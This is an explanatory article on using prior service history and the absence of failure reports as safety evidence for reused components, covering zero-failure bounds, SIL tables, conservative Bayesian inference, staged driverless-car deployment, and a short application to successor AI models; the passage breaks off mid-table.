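# Prior service history and the absence of reported failures as safety evidence for reused components and AI models

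## What does it mean to argue safety from prior use?

An argument from prior use treats a component's good record in one application as a reason to trust it in another. The component may be a pump, a circuit board, an operating system or a piece of control software. Engineers in aviation, railways, nuclear power and car making use such arguments, and people who assess AI systems have begun to use them too. The *Software Service History Handbook* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes the approach as simple in theory but "extremely problematic" in practice, because applicants struggled to measure past performance and to show that it was relevant.

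An argument from prior use is usually one part of a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a product, service or system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case therefore always concerns a component in a particular use and setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that join them. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this controller is safe enough for this boiler". Evidence, such as test results, analyses and field data, establishes the facts. An argument is the rule that connects those facts to the claim. When an engineer argues from prior use, the evidence is the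 component's record, and the rule connecting it to the claim needs more premises than people usually state.

### Why reuse leaves a gap in the evidence

Reuse saves money and can also be safer, because a new program contains new mistakes. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first, so a program that its makers have corrected over years of use has probably lost its worst ones.

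Engineers normally support a claim about critical software by documenting how it was built and checked. DO-178B, a standard for airborne software, sets 66 objectives for programs whose failure would do the most harm, covering planning, development, verification, quality assurance, configuration management and dealings with the certifying authority. A manufacturer can collect the documents while writing a new program, but often can't get them for a program it buys or inherits. Ferrell and Ferrell list the usual cases: off-the-shelf software, software developed to another standard, and software older than DO-178B. A vendor may keep its design documents private or may never have written any. An open-source library may have hundreds of contributors and no statement of requirements. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) adds a case in which the documents exist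 but are insufficient, because the original certificate covers a less demanding use than the new one.

People tend to rely on service history when they have the least other evidence, but it can fill only part of the gap. Years of operation amount to a long test, so service history is relevant to many of DO-178B's objectives, about 60% of which concern verification, though it gives no direct evidence of how developers planned or designed the program. The Ministry of Defence applies the same safety requirements to off-the-shelf and historic products as to bespoke ones.

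### Service history and its other names

A component's service history is a record of how long it ran, where, in which version, and with what reported failures. DO-178B defines product service history more narrowly, as "a contiguous period of time" in which the software runs in a known environment and someone records its successive failures. Ferrell and Ferrell explain that the period must be contiguous so that an applicant cannot leave out the months in which the software ran badly or lay dormant.

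The argument has several names. Aviation documents call it product service history, and other industries call it in-service history, field data or item history. Space engineers call it heritage. The most common name in industrial and automotive standards is "proven in use". *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of reusable designs and safety arguments, quotes the definition from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. For an element to be proven in use, dangerous design faults must be improbable enough that each safety function relying on it still reaches its required safety integrity level (SIL). A safety function is a task such as closing a fuel valve when the pressure passes a limit. A SIL is one of four bands that set how often such a function may fail, and SIL 4 is the strictest.

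That definition requires a low probability, not proof. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Graydon, 2013) is a reply on a mailing list of safety engineers to Steve Tockey, who had called the name "patently absurd". Tockey would have preferred a clumsier but more accurate phrase, to the effect that enough real-world use has made serious defects suitably improbable.

### A running example

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 200 identical valve controllers, each a small computer that reads a pressure sensor and opens or closes a valve. Each has run continuously for two years, about 3.5 million hours in total, and nobody has reported a failure. A plant wants to reuse the controller in a safety function of its own but has no design documents, so its engineers want to know what they can claim from the service record alone.

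### How a deterministic program can have a failure rate

A fault is a defect in the component, such as a wrong instruction in the controller's program. A failure is an occasion when the component behaves wrongly. The failure rate is the probability of failure per hour of continuous use, or per demand for a component that acts only when called on. Littlewood gives an example of each. An aircraft's flight controls may be required to have a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour, while the software-based protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station had to meet a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands.

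Some engineers and computer scientists balk at giving software a failure rate at all. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), which concerns the car industry's safety standard, states a common view: software does not fail randomly as hardware does, because its errors are systematic, the result of wrong specifications or coding mistakes. Metal fatigues and code does not. Given the same internal state and the same inputs, a deterministic program does the same thing every time, and it is fair to ask what a probability could then be about. (The same paper goes on to explain that a proven-in-use argument must show an observed incident rate below a prescribed level, which is hard to square with software having no rate.)

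Littlewood argues that the probability of failure concerns the arrival of inputs. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault, but nobody knows when that input will next arrive and cause a failure. Schäbe and Braband put this more formally. They divide all possible input histories into a set to which the program responds correctly and a normally far smaller set to which it responds wrongly. Each history determines the program's output, but the environment supplies histories more or less at random and occasionally supplies one from the smaller set.

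Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, trace the objection to a confusion between "deterministic" and "predictable". A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic program that returns the same number whenever it is given the same input, but it is designed so that nobody can practicably work out the number without running it. Statistical reasoning applies wherever outcomes are uncertain, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

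The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987, had faults of this sort. Schäbe and Braband describe two of them. One was triggered only when an operator typed a particular unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, which took practice. The other involved a variable that the program increased by one each time instead of setting it to a fixed value, so it occasionally overflowed to zero and the software skipped its safety checks. Both faults were in the program from the start. The first also shows that a failure rate can rise without any change to the code, in this case because operators became more skilful.

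Littlewood insists that reliability belongs to a product in a particular environment, never to the product alone. It depends on the operational profile, which is the kinds of inputs and conditions a component meets and how often it meets each. A fault whose trigger is rare in that profile can stay hidden for a very long time. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on faults in large IBM systems. In each of nine products, roughly a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years.

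A regulator can still reject estimates of software failure rates. DO-178B does not accept the methods examined for estimating the probability of software errors, because none earned enough confidence for airborne systems. Ferrell and Ferrell call this a virtual moratorium on software reliability figures under that standard. It creates a problem for service history, which is essentially an argument about how often the remaining faults will cause failures, so the standard accepts qualitative judgements of the record instead. These doubts about the quality of the estimates do not support the view that a deterministic program cannot have a failure rate. IEC 61508 includes an annex with a probabilistic method for existing software, though *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the annex is for information only.

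### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument from a clean record runs as follows.

1. The component is the same as the one in the record.
2. The new use is like the old use.
3. The exposure was large enough, exposure being the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred.
4. People would have noticed any failure, recognised it as a failure and recorded it.
5. The record contains no failures, or few.

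The conclusion is that, in its new use, the component will probably fail no more often than some stated limit. The component may still have faults, because a program with a dozen faults can have an excellent record if their triggers are rare enough.

Premise 5 is that the file contains no reports of failure. Together with premise 4, it implies that none of the 200 controllers failed. Premise 3 lets us infer from this that the failure rate at the old sites was low, and premises 1 and 2 let us apply that rate to the plant. Because each step depends on the one before, extra evidence for one premise cannot make up for a lack of evidence for another. For example, ten times as many hours would not help if they came from a different program.

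The valve controllers' 3.5 million hours might well belong to a different program. Schäbe and Braband hold that fixing a bug in a component usually makes it a different component. Ferrell and Ferrell describe cases where a vendor issues a patch and only some customers install it. If that had happened with the valve controllers, the hours would be split between two versions, perhaps in unknown proportions.

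The controllers might also be identical but used differently. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a product with 10,000 copies in service, of which only 10 work in conditions similar to the intended ones. An assessor who counts all 10,000 overstates the number of relevant copies by a factor of 1,000. The best-known real case is the Ariane 5 rocket, lost on a test flight in 1996. Its designers had reused guidance software that had a good record on Ariane 4 but could not handle the new rocket's flight path.

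Counting hours can easily overstate a component's exposure. Ferrell and Ferrell observe that the argument strictly depends on the component having repeatedly performed the functions in question, not on time. Time serves as a stand-in because a longer period makes it more likely that every function has been performed. They give the example of software that runs only during landing, for which total flight hours would be an absurd measure. Suppose the valve controller has a routine for closing the valve in an emergency, and no emergency arose at any of the old sites. The record then contains 3.5 million hours of operation but no exposure for the routine that matters most to the plant. Schäbe and Braband also want a record of when each unit was out of service, since a controller that spent a year in a storeroom had no chance to fail in operation during that year.

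Premise 4 depends on people's habits. An engineer who finds a controller frozen may restart it and think no more about it. Ferrell and Ferrell mention users who work around a problem and stop reporting it, and vendors who do not ask for repeat reports of a known problem. Under these conditions, a component may have failed many times even if its record shows no failures.

Only premise 5 can be read directly from the record, which may be why it is the one people quote. It also need not hold perfectly, since a failure rate can be low without being zero. If a dangerous failure were reported, the plant would have to argue for a higher rate, which it might find unacceptable. If any of these premises fails, the plant loses the reason the record seemed to give for thinking the controller safe, but this does not show that the controller is dangerous.

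The argument depends heavily on the word "like" in premise 2. Graydon regards proven in use as an argument by analogy, and he reports some philosophers' objection to all such arguments. If an engineer knows that the controller works whenever certain conditions hold, and the plant meets those conditions, she can say so directly and does not need the analogy. If she does not know the conditions, she cannot tell whether the plant resembles the old sites in the respects that matter.

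Schäbe and Braband's two sets of input histories suggest a partial reply. Premise 2 strictly requires that histories from the faulty set occur equally often in both uses, which nobody can check without knowing where the faults are. But if all the inputs have the same distribution in both uses, the faulty histories will occur equally often wherever they lie. An engineer can therefore compare operational profiles without having found any faults. However, the match must extend to every input that could matter, including those nobody thought to measure. The reply also doesn't remove Graydon's doubt that engineers know what likeness means for many software systems.

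The same argument now appears in AI: a developer deployed one model, the predecessor, without known serious harm; the successor, which derives from it or replaces it, is similar; so the successor is safe enough to deploy. Lee and colleagues illustrate this reasoning with an updated language model whose two earlier versions ran safely in production for over a year and which scores at least as well as they did on safety benchmarks. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) had already proposed accepting machine-learning components in safety-critical fields as proven in use. Premise 1 is false for a successor, so the argument has to rely on similarity instead of sameness. Lee and colleagues caution that such analogies weaken as the two systems diverge in architecture or context.

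## How much failure-free operation is enough?

Suppose that any failure of the 200 valve controllers would have been recorded, that nobody has changed the program, and that the plant will use the controller exactly as the old sites did. Each of these assumptions could be wrong, but if they all hold, what remains is to calculate how low a failure rate 3.5 million hours without a failure can support.

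### The zero-failure bound

If the controller fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and what happens in one hour doesn't affect the next, its chance of running for T hours without failure is exp(−rT). This formula comes from dividing the T hours into many short intervals, each with a failure probability of r times its length, and multiplying together the probabilities of surviving each one. Controllers that failed once in a million hours on average would therefore have about a 3% chance of completing 3.5 million hours without a failure. Such a record means that either the failure rate is lower than one in a million hours or the operators were lucky.

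The zero-failure bound at confidence level C is the failure rate r at which the chance of no failures in T hours, exp(−rT), is 1 − C. This gives T = −ln(1 − C)/r. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3 and −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, an engineer needs about 3/r failure-free hours to claim a rate below r with 95% confidence, and 4.6/r with 99%. For a component that acts only on demand, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of failure per demand. When p is small, the engineer needs about 3/p failure-free demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

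For the valve controllers, 3 divided by 3.5 million is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The SIL 2 band for continuous use runs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, so the controllers just fall inside it. At 99% confidence the bound rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and they drop into SIL 1, although the record is the same. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give figures for both confidence levels and endorse neither as a general standard. Their tables, with the matching SILs, come to this:

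| SIL | Failure probability per demand below | Clean demands for 95% | Clean demands for 99% | Failure rate per hour below | Clean hours for 95% | Clean hours for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |

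(The annex to IEC 61508 lists amounts about ten times as large, because it works from the strict end of each band.)

For the emergency closing routine, only emergencies count as exposure. Suppose the old sites had 40 emergencies between them and the valve closed every time. The 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is then about 0.07 per demand. That is good enough for SIL 1, but SIL 2 requires 300 demands without a failure.

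A quick calculation is often enough to reject a claim. Schäbe and Braband do this for the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, using rough assumptions about how many patients each unit treated. By 2 June 1985, the day before the first known overdose, the machines had run for perhaps 50,000 hours without failure, a sixth of what SIL 1 requires. The guidance component that Ariane 5 inherited had flown 116 missions on Ariane 4, at about an hour each. Even if nothing about the rocket had changed, 116 failure-free hours would support a failure rate no lower than about 2.6% per hour.

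### Where the method runs out

The required exposure grows in proportion to the reliability claimed, and for the most demanding claims it is impractically long. Showing at 95% confidence that aircraft flight controls meet their limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years for a single unit. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 342 years, with no changes to the software. Butler and Finelli state their conclusion in the title of their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Ladkin and Littlewood count it as one of the two canonical papers on the subject, together with *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, which Littlewood and Strigini published the same year.

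Driverless cars face the same difficulty at a less extreme rate. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, at the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Strigini (2021) restates this as 12.5 years of continuous driving by 100 vehicles at 25 miles per hour. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for checking a car's decisions while it drives, compares the 275 million miles with the 20 million that the developer Waymo then claimed. Showing that the cars are ten times safer than human drivers would require ten times the distance, again without a death.

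The zero-failure bound starts from a failure rate and gives the probability of a clean record. A plant manager wants the reverse, the probability that the next years will be clean given the record so far. To calculate it, she needs a prior, which states how plausible each possible rate was before anyone looked at the record. If she knows nothing about the rate beforehand and treats all rates as equally plausible, the probability of surviving another t hours after T clean hours is T/(T + t), a result given in Littlewood and Strigini's paper. When t equals T, this is one half, so however long a system has run without failing, the record alone gives only even odds that it will run as long again.

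The fleet of 200 controllers therefore has a 50% chance of running another two years without a failure. A single controller that runs at the plant for 20 years has about a 95% chance of never failing, because it adds only about 175,000 hours to a record of 3.5 million. By the same formula, 99% confidence that a future period will be failure-free requires a failure-free record 99 times as long. A manufacturer whose whole product line must never fail during its service life can't get such a record, since it would first have to run 99 product lines to the end of their lives without a failure.

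### The dispute over software failure rates

All these calculations assume independent outcomes and a constant probability of failure. A sequence of yes-or-no trials that meets both conditions, like repeated tosses of one coin, is a Bernoulli process. Its counterpart in continuous time is a Poisson process. Even engineers who agree that it makes sense to speak of a program's probability of failure disagree about whether real software meets these conditions.

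Ladkin and Littlewood accept the mathematics but doubt most attempts to use it. They report that many developers want to look up a SIL from their operating hours, which in their view "generally won't work". In their main example, a client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an existing operating system that has logged about 100 million failure-free hours, well over what the table requires. But an operating system carries information forward from one moment to the next, so its hours are not independent trials. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and its input is everything the system received during the run, with the timings. Hardly any such sequence will ever occur twice. The logged runs cover a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone would show that future inputs will match them.

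Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, adds a simpler reason. If a system's failure rate is constant, it is equally likely to fail in the next few microseconds at any time. But an operating system that has just started will almost certainly survive them, because otherwise nobody could use it, while one on the verge of an inevitable crash will certainly fail. Ladkin expects that somebody could get around this example, but he thinks the deeper difficulties would remain. He is also somewhat surprised that the annex to IEC 61508 recommends its statistical approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

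Ladkin and Littlewood write that exactly the same sparse set of inputs must occur in the future. This part of their demand looks stricter than is statistically necessary. The logged runs need only be a fair sample of future runs, though showing that they are may still be very hard.

Some software meets the strict conditions. A protection system in a nuclear power station typically starts from a fixed state, monitors a few measurements over a short period, acts if necessary, and then resets. Nothing carries over from one demand to the next, so the demands are separate trials. A program with some memory can also qualify. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a controller that stores recent temperatures to judge how fast they are rising. They split it into a part that calculates the rate of rise from the readings and a part that responds when the rate is too high. The second part needs no memory, so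 the mathematics applies to it.

Schäbe and Braband think such restrictions unnecessary. Starting from their picture of input histories, they treat each fault as a separate source of failures with its own irregular pattern in time. They then appeal to a theorem that Grigelionis proved in 1963. When many independent sources each produce events rarely, the combined stream approaches a Poisson process, whatever the individual patterns. They compare this to the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many small independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. For the argument to hold, the faults must be rare and independent of one another, the environment must trigger them more or less at random, the pattern of use must not drift, and operators must restart the system after a failure. These conditions need only hold approximately. Schäbe and Braband also point out that a 1975 paper by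 Littlewood had already given reliability engineers "carte blanche" to assume a Poisson distribution in such situations.

Dewi Daniels and Nick Tudor, in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the whole approach. Their best argument is a set of small programs for which the bound is badly misleading. One program adds 1 to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, and on the next run the counter wraps round to zero and the output is wrong. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it will have run correctly for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020, and it will fail the next day. In both cases the calculated confidence is highest just before the failure. Daniels and Tudor also object to adding up hours across copies. The formula treats a million copies running for an hour each as equivalent to one copy running for a million hours,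 but the one-hour runs give no reason to expect any copy to survive its second hour.

That last objection applies to the valve controllers. Their 3.5 million hours come from 200 units, none of which ran for longer than two years. If the program contains a counter that overflows after three years of continuous running, all 200 would fail at that point, but the record would contain no sign of the fault. The 95% figure for 20 failure-free years at the plant would then be invalid. If a restart clears the memory, restarting the plant's controller every year would be a simple precaution, because the controller would never run continuously for longer than the record covers.

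The three sides disagree less about these examples than their tone suggests. The counter violates Ladkin and Littlewood's rule that nothing may carry over between trials. It also falls outside Schäbe and Braband's theorem, which requires many small sources of failure and no dominant one. The leap-day program has run for 35,040 hours without encountering a leap day, so its owner has counted the wrong kind of exposure. Defenders of failure rates can fairly reply that their methods never covered such programs. Daniels and Tudor can reply that nobody can identify such programs from a clean record, and that most programs carry information from one trial to the next. They would rather have evidence that the software is safe before it enters service, but the plant cannot easily get this because it has no design documents.

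On balance, the bound is most trustworthy for simple devices that reset between demands. For software that runs for months and accumulates data, the bound depends on certain conditions, and an engineer has to argue from knowledge of the program that they hold. Schäbe and Braband's theorem makes the conditions easier to meet, but it doesn't show that a given program meets them.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

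Littlewood and Strigini's even odds apply to someone who knows only the record, but engineers usually know more. They may have analysed the code, watched the developers work, or used similar systems, and Bayesian inference lets them combine such knowledge with the record. But they must then specify a complete prior, with a probability for every range of failure rates, however narrow. Few people can honestly do this. If they fill the gaps with a convenient curve, its shape can produce confidence that no evidence supports.

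*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced conservative Bayesian inference as a way around this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the lowest confidence given by any complete prior consistent with them.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example simple enough to work by hand. An assessor examines a protection system that must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, the SIL 4 limit. Its developers aimed for a stricter target of one failure in 100,000. Based on what she knows of their work, she is 75% confident they reached it. She has no further opinion about the failure probability.

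Her partial prior puts a weight of 75% somewhere between 0 and 10⁻⁵, and 25% somewhere above. The worst complete prior places each weight where it most reduces her confidence in the claim after a clean run. The 75% goes exactly on 10⁻⁵, because the least reliable system in that range is the least likely to have produced the clean run. The 25% goes just above 10⁻⁴, where a system is only just bad enough to make the claim false, because a much worse one would probably have failed already. No other complete prior that fits her partial prior gives a lower confidence.

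A system that fails once in 100,000 demands has a 0.905 probability of handling 10,000 demands without a failure. For a system that fails once in 10,000, the probability is 0.368. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.75 × 0.905 = 0.679 and 0.25 × 0.368 = 0.092. After 10,000 failure-free demands, her confidence that she has the good system would therefore rise from 75% to 0.679/0.771, or 88%. With her knowledge of the developers, she would reach 95% after about 20,500 failure-free demands, nearly a third fewer than the 30,000 the zero-failure bound requires.

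The saving depends entirely on her starting with 75% confidence in the strict target. If she had started at 50%, she would have needed about 32,700 demands, and at 10% about 57,000. That starting confidence has to come from knowing how the software was built and checked, so the plant's engineers would struggle to defend even a modest figure.

The two failure probabilities in the worst prior represent the least favourable reading of the assessor's evidence, not a belief that the system must have one or the other, and they change with the question. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) ask how likely a system is to get through its next demands, whereas Salako and Zhao ask whether its failure probability lies below a limit. Someone who treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible needs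 4,602 failure-free demands to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also be failure-free. Salako and Muhammad keep only three figures from that prior, the weights on a very low, a low and a higher range, and use the worst prior consistent with them. The requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where the ranges meet, which means that the smooth shape of the original prior had supplied about nine tenths of the apparent evidence.

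Under either approach, a failure greatly increases the number of demands needed. After a single failure, the person with the complete prior needs 9,229 demands in all, and the conservative assessor needs between about 52,000 and 63,000. For some partial priors, no amount of later success is enough, because the assessor has said too little to rule out a very unreliable system.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

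The conservative calculation still treats the demands as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) examined what happens if the assessor is not quite sure of that. They used a model by the statistician Klotz whose two unknowns are the probability of failure on any given demand and the probability of failure immediately after another failure. Outcomes are independent if the two probabilities are equal, while failures and successes both cluster if the second is higher.

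If outcomes are perfectly correlated, the first one determines all the others. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given demand then has a 99.99% chance of completing a run without failure, whether the run is ten demands or ten million. Similar situations can arise in ordinary testing. The test demands may all be easy, the procedure that generates them may never reach the inputs that cause trouble, or a faulty check for wrong answers may let failures pass unnoticed. In any of these cases, more testing of the same kind produces more successes without adding information about the system's reliability.

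The assessor with 75% confidence in the strict target might also allow a 5% chance that outcomes cluster. The worst prior assigns this 5% to a system that just misses the limit and whose outcomes are all the same. The percentages below follow from Salako and Zhao's theorem. The last column replaces her confidence in the strict target with 75% confidence that the software has no faults.

| Clean demands | Outcomes certainly independent | 5% doubt about independence | Same doubt, but 75% confident of no faults |
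|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 30,000 | 98% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99% | 43% | 94% |

With a 5% doubt, her confidence peaks at about 90% after some 36,000 demands and then falls towards zero. This is because even a system that meets the strict target fails about once in 100,000 demands, so it should have failed about three times by 300,000. If there have been no failures by then, a problem with the tests is a better explanation for the record than a system that meets the target.

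If the software may be free of faults, the assessor's confidence no longer falls as the failure-free record grows, because fault-free software can produce a clean run of any length. Some doubt remains, because a worthless test would give the same results as a perfect system however long the run. Confidence therefore levels off at 0.75/(0.75 + 0.05), or about 94%. Salako and Zhao consider fault-freeness a reasonable hope for a simple reactor protection system but exclude it for autonomous vehicles, which rely on imperfect machine learning.

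Even a very small doubt about whether test outcomes are independent can greatly weaken what an assessor can claim from a clean record. In one of Salako and Zhao's calculations, a system passes 100,000 tests. An assessor who is certain that the outcomes are independent can claim with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If she allows a 0.35% chance that outcomes cluster, she can claim only that it is below 0.1. The opposite doubt, that a failure makes the next demand less likely to fail, has no visible effect on what she can claim from a clean record.

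A few isolated failures can even help, because they prove that the outcomes are not all the same and that someone is able to notice a failure. This rules out the most damaging explanation for a failure-free record. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the number of successes required.

The column falls because the calculation combines an extreme form of clustering with an assessor who cannot rule it out, so it should not be read as a warning against long records. Klotz's model is also crude, since it keeps the degree of clustering constant. Salako and Zhao's practical advice is still sound: beyond a certain point, effort is better spent ruling out the bad reasons for a clean record than extending it. An engineer might learn more from an afternoon of feeding a few valve controllers a false pressure reading, and seeing whether anyone at the site records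 the result, than from another million hours of operation.

### Staged deployment

For systems such as driverless cars, no developer can gather enough evidence of safety before the public starts to use them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the resulting circular problem, in which developers should not deploy the cars on a large scale until they know the cars are safe enough, but can only find that out through large-scale deployment.

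Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, reduce this circularity by requiring the developer to show at the outset only that an accident is unlikely during a first, limited period of use, rather than that the cars will be safe over their whole service life. If that period passes safely, the record supports a longer one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to put a lower limit on the chance of failure-free operation up to a given horizon, which is extended as safe operation accumulates.

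Accident-free driving can support a stronger claim when the developer already has grounds for confidence in the system. Suppose a developer can justify 90% confidence that its system will never cause a certain kind of accident, but doesn't know how often accidents would happen in the other 10% of cases. Before any driving, the developer can guarantee only a 90% chance of completing the first stage without an accident, because a bad system might crash at once. After some distance without an accident, a very dangerous system is no longer credible, and a very slightly dangerous one would be unlikely to have an accident over the same distance again. The worst remaining possibility is a system that averages one accident per roughly 1.4 times the distance already driven. Even allowing for that possibility, the chance of covering the same distance again without an accident is at least 97%. Without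 prior knowledge, the developer could claim only a 50% chance.

A developer that accepts a 3% risk per stage could therefore double the total distance at each stage, and ten doublings would take it from 1,000 miles to about a million. Under the developer's prior, the chance of ever having an accident is at most 10%, so the risks of the stages don't simply add up. A more cautious developer could increase the total distance by 10% at each stage and keep the risk of each stage below 0.5%.

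Strigini (2023) presents gradually increasing the number of cars on the road as a way to limit the risk of a mishap across the whole fleet, because the developer is likely to discover an unsafe system while few cars are in use. The gradual increase does not make the cars themselves safer. Most of the risk lies in the first stage, when there is no operating record, so that stage should be short. The evidence also covers only the kind of driving that the early cars did.

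The 90% figure is again the weak point. A developer would struggle to defend the claim that a driverless car "will never cause this accident" and would have to argue instead for a very low accident rate, which supports a prediction of safe operation over a long distance but not an unlimited one. A single accident also defeats the simple version of the argument, because it refutes the claim that the system can never cause one, and the developer has said nothing about how bad a faulty system might be. Salako and Muhammad explain that, for priors of this form, the guaranteed chance of further safe operation then drops to zero, however many safe miles came before.

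## When is the absence of reports evidence that nothing failed?

So far the valve controllers' 3.5 million hours have counted in full, on the assumption that the manufacturer would have heard of any failure. The manufacturer has received no failure reports, either because the controllers did not fail or because they failed and nobody told the manufacturer. The more likely the second possibility is, the weaker the absence of reports is as evidence that nothing failed.

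### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have long treated the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy, usually with the example that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, compare this example with the similar-looking argument that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Scientists routinely reason this second way. An engineer who calls a controller safe because nobody has reported a failure does too, and she needs to know what makes such an argument good or bad.

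The philosopher Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, examined when this kind of reasoning is legitimate and when it is fallacious. His test, which he developed further in *Rules for reasoning from knowledge and lack of knowledge*, is epistemic closure. A body of information is closed on a question if it would contain the relevant fact if that fact were true. Hahn and colleagues repeat his example of a railway timetable. If the entry for the 13:00 from London to Newcastle does not list Hatfield, a passenger can infer that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop.

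Closure can also be partial. Hahn and colleagues give the example of someone who asks whether a colleague called Smith is coming to a staff picnic, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. This is no evidence either way if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everybody has replied, it means Smith is coming. A manufacturer's file of failure reports is more like the organiser's inbox than the timetable, because it contains only the reports that people took the trouble to send.

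The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen sharply over two decades because, he said, he would have heard about it by now. But the fall had attracted little news coverage, so the fact that he hadn't heard about it was poor evidence that it hadn't happened. The same reasoning works well for a sports fan who worries that the team has traded its star player, because reporters would cover the trade at once.

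Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, put all these cases on one scale. They treat the textbook fallacies as weak arguments rather than unsound ones, and argue that probability theory can measure how weak they are. For a service record, the measure is the probability of seeing no failure reports if the component is safe, divided by the probability of seeing none if it is unsafe. If the two probabilities are equal, the absence of reports is no evidence either way.

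The calculation also shows why a failure report is usually stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a record has a 60% chance of containing a failure report if the component is unsafe, and a 5% chance of containing a false one if it is safe. An engineer who starts at even odds should be 92% sure that the component is unsafe after seeing a report (0.60/0.65), but only 70% sure that it is safe after seeing none (0.95/1.35). Hahn and colleagues show that, from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one whenever a better-than-chance test misses real effects more often than it raises false alarms.

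People seem to make some of these adjustments without mathematics. Hahn and colleagues gave 73 students and staff at Cardiff University short dialogues and asked how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from positive evidence scored 4.53 on average and arguments from negative evidence 4.27. The reliability of the source made a much larger difference, with averages of 5.58 for reliable sources and 3.21 for unreliable ones. But the dialogues told participants where the evidence came from, whereas an engineer who reads "no failures reported" in a supplier's brochure usually doesn't know who was supposed to report them.

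### The corrected bound

The reporting probability, q, is the chance that people notice a failure, recognise it as one and record it. Suppose an unsafe controller design would have produced an average of five failures over the recorded period, while a safe one would have produced practically none. The unsafe design would then have produced an average of 5q reports, and the chance of no reports would be exp(−5q). If people report 90% of failures, that chance is about 1.1%, so an empty record favours the safe design by about 90 to 1. If they report 5%, the chance is 78% and an empty record favours the safe design by only 1.3 to 1. An engineer who started at even odds would end up 99% confident that the design is safe in the first case and 56% confident in the second.

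The zero-failure bound needs the same correction. If failures occur at a rate of r per hour and each has a probability q of being reported, reports arrive at a rate of qr per hour. The chance of no reports in T hours is exp(−qrT). This is 5% when r is about 3/(qT), which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. T hours without a report are thus equivalent evidence to qT hours without a failure under complete reporting. With q = 0.1, the controllers' 3.5 million hours count as 350,000, and the 95% bound rises from 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, in the SIL 2 band, to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶, in the SIL 1 band.

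| Reporting probability | Odds an empty file gives for the safe design | 95% bound for the valve controllers, per hour | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 148 to 1 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
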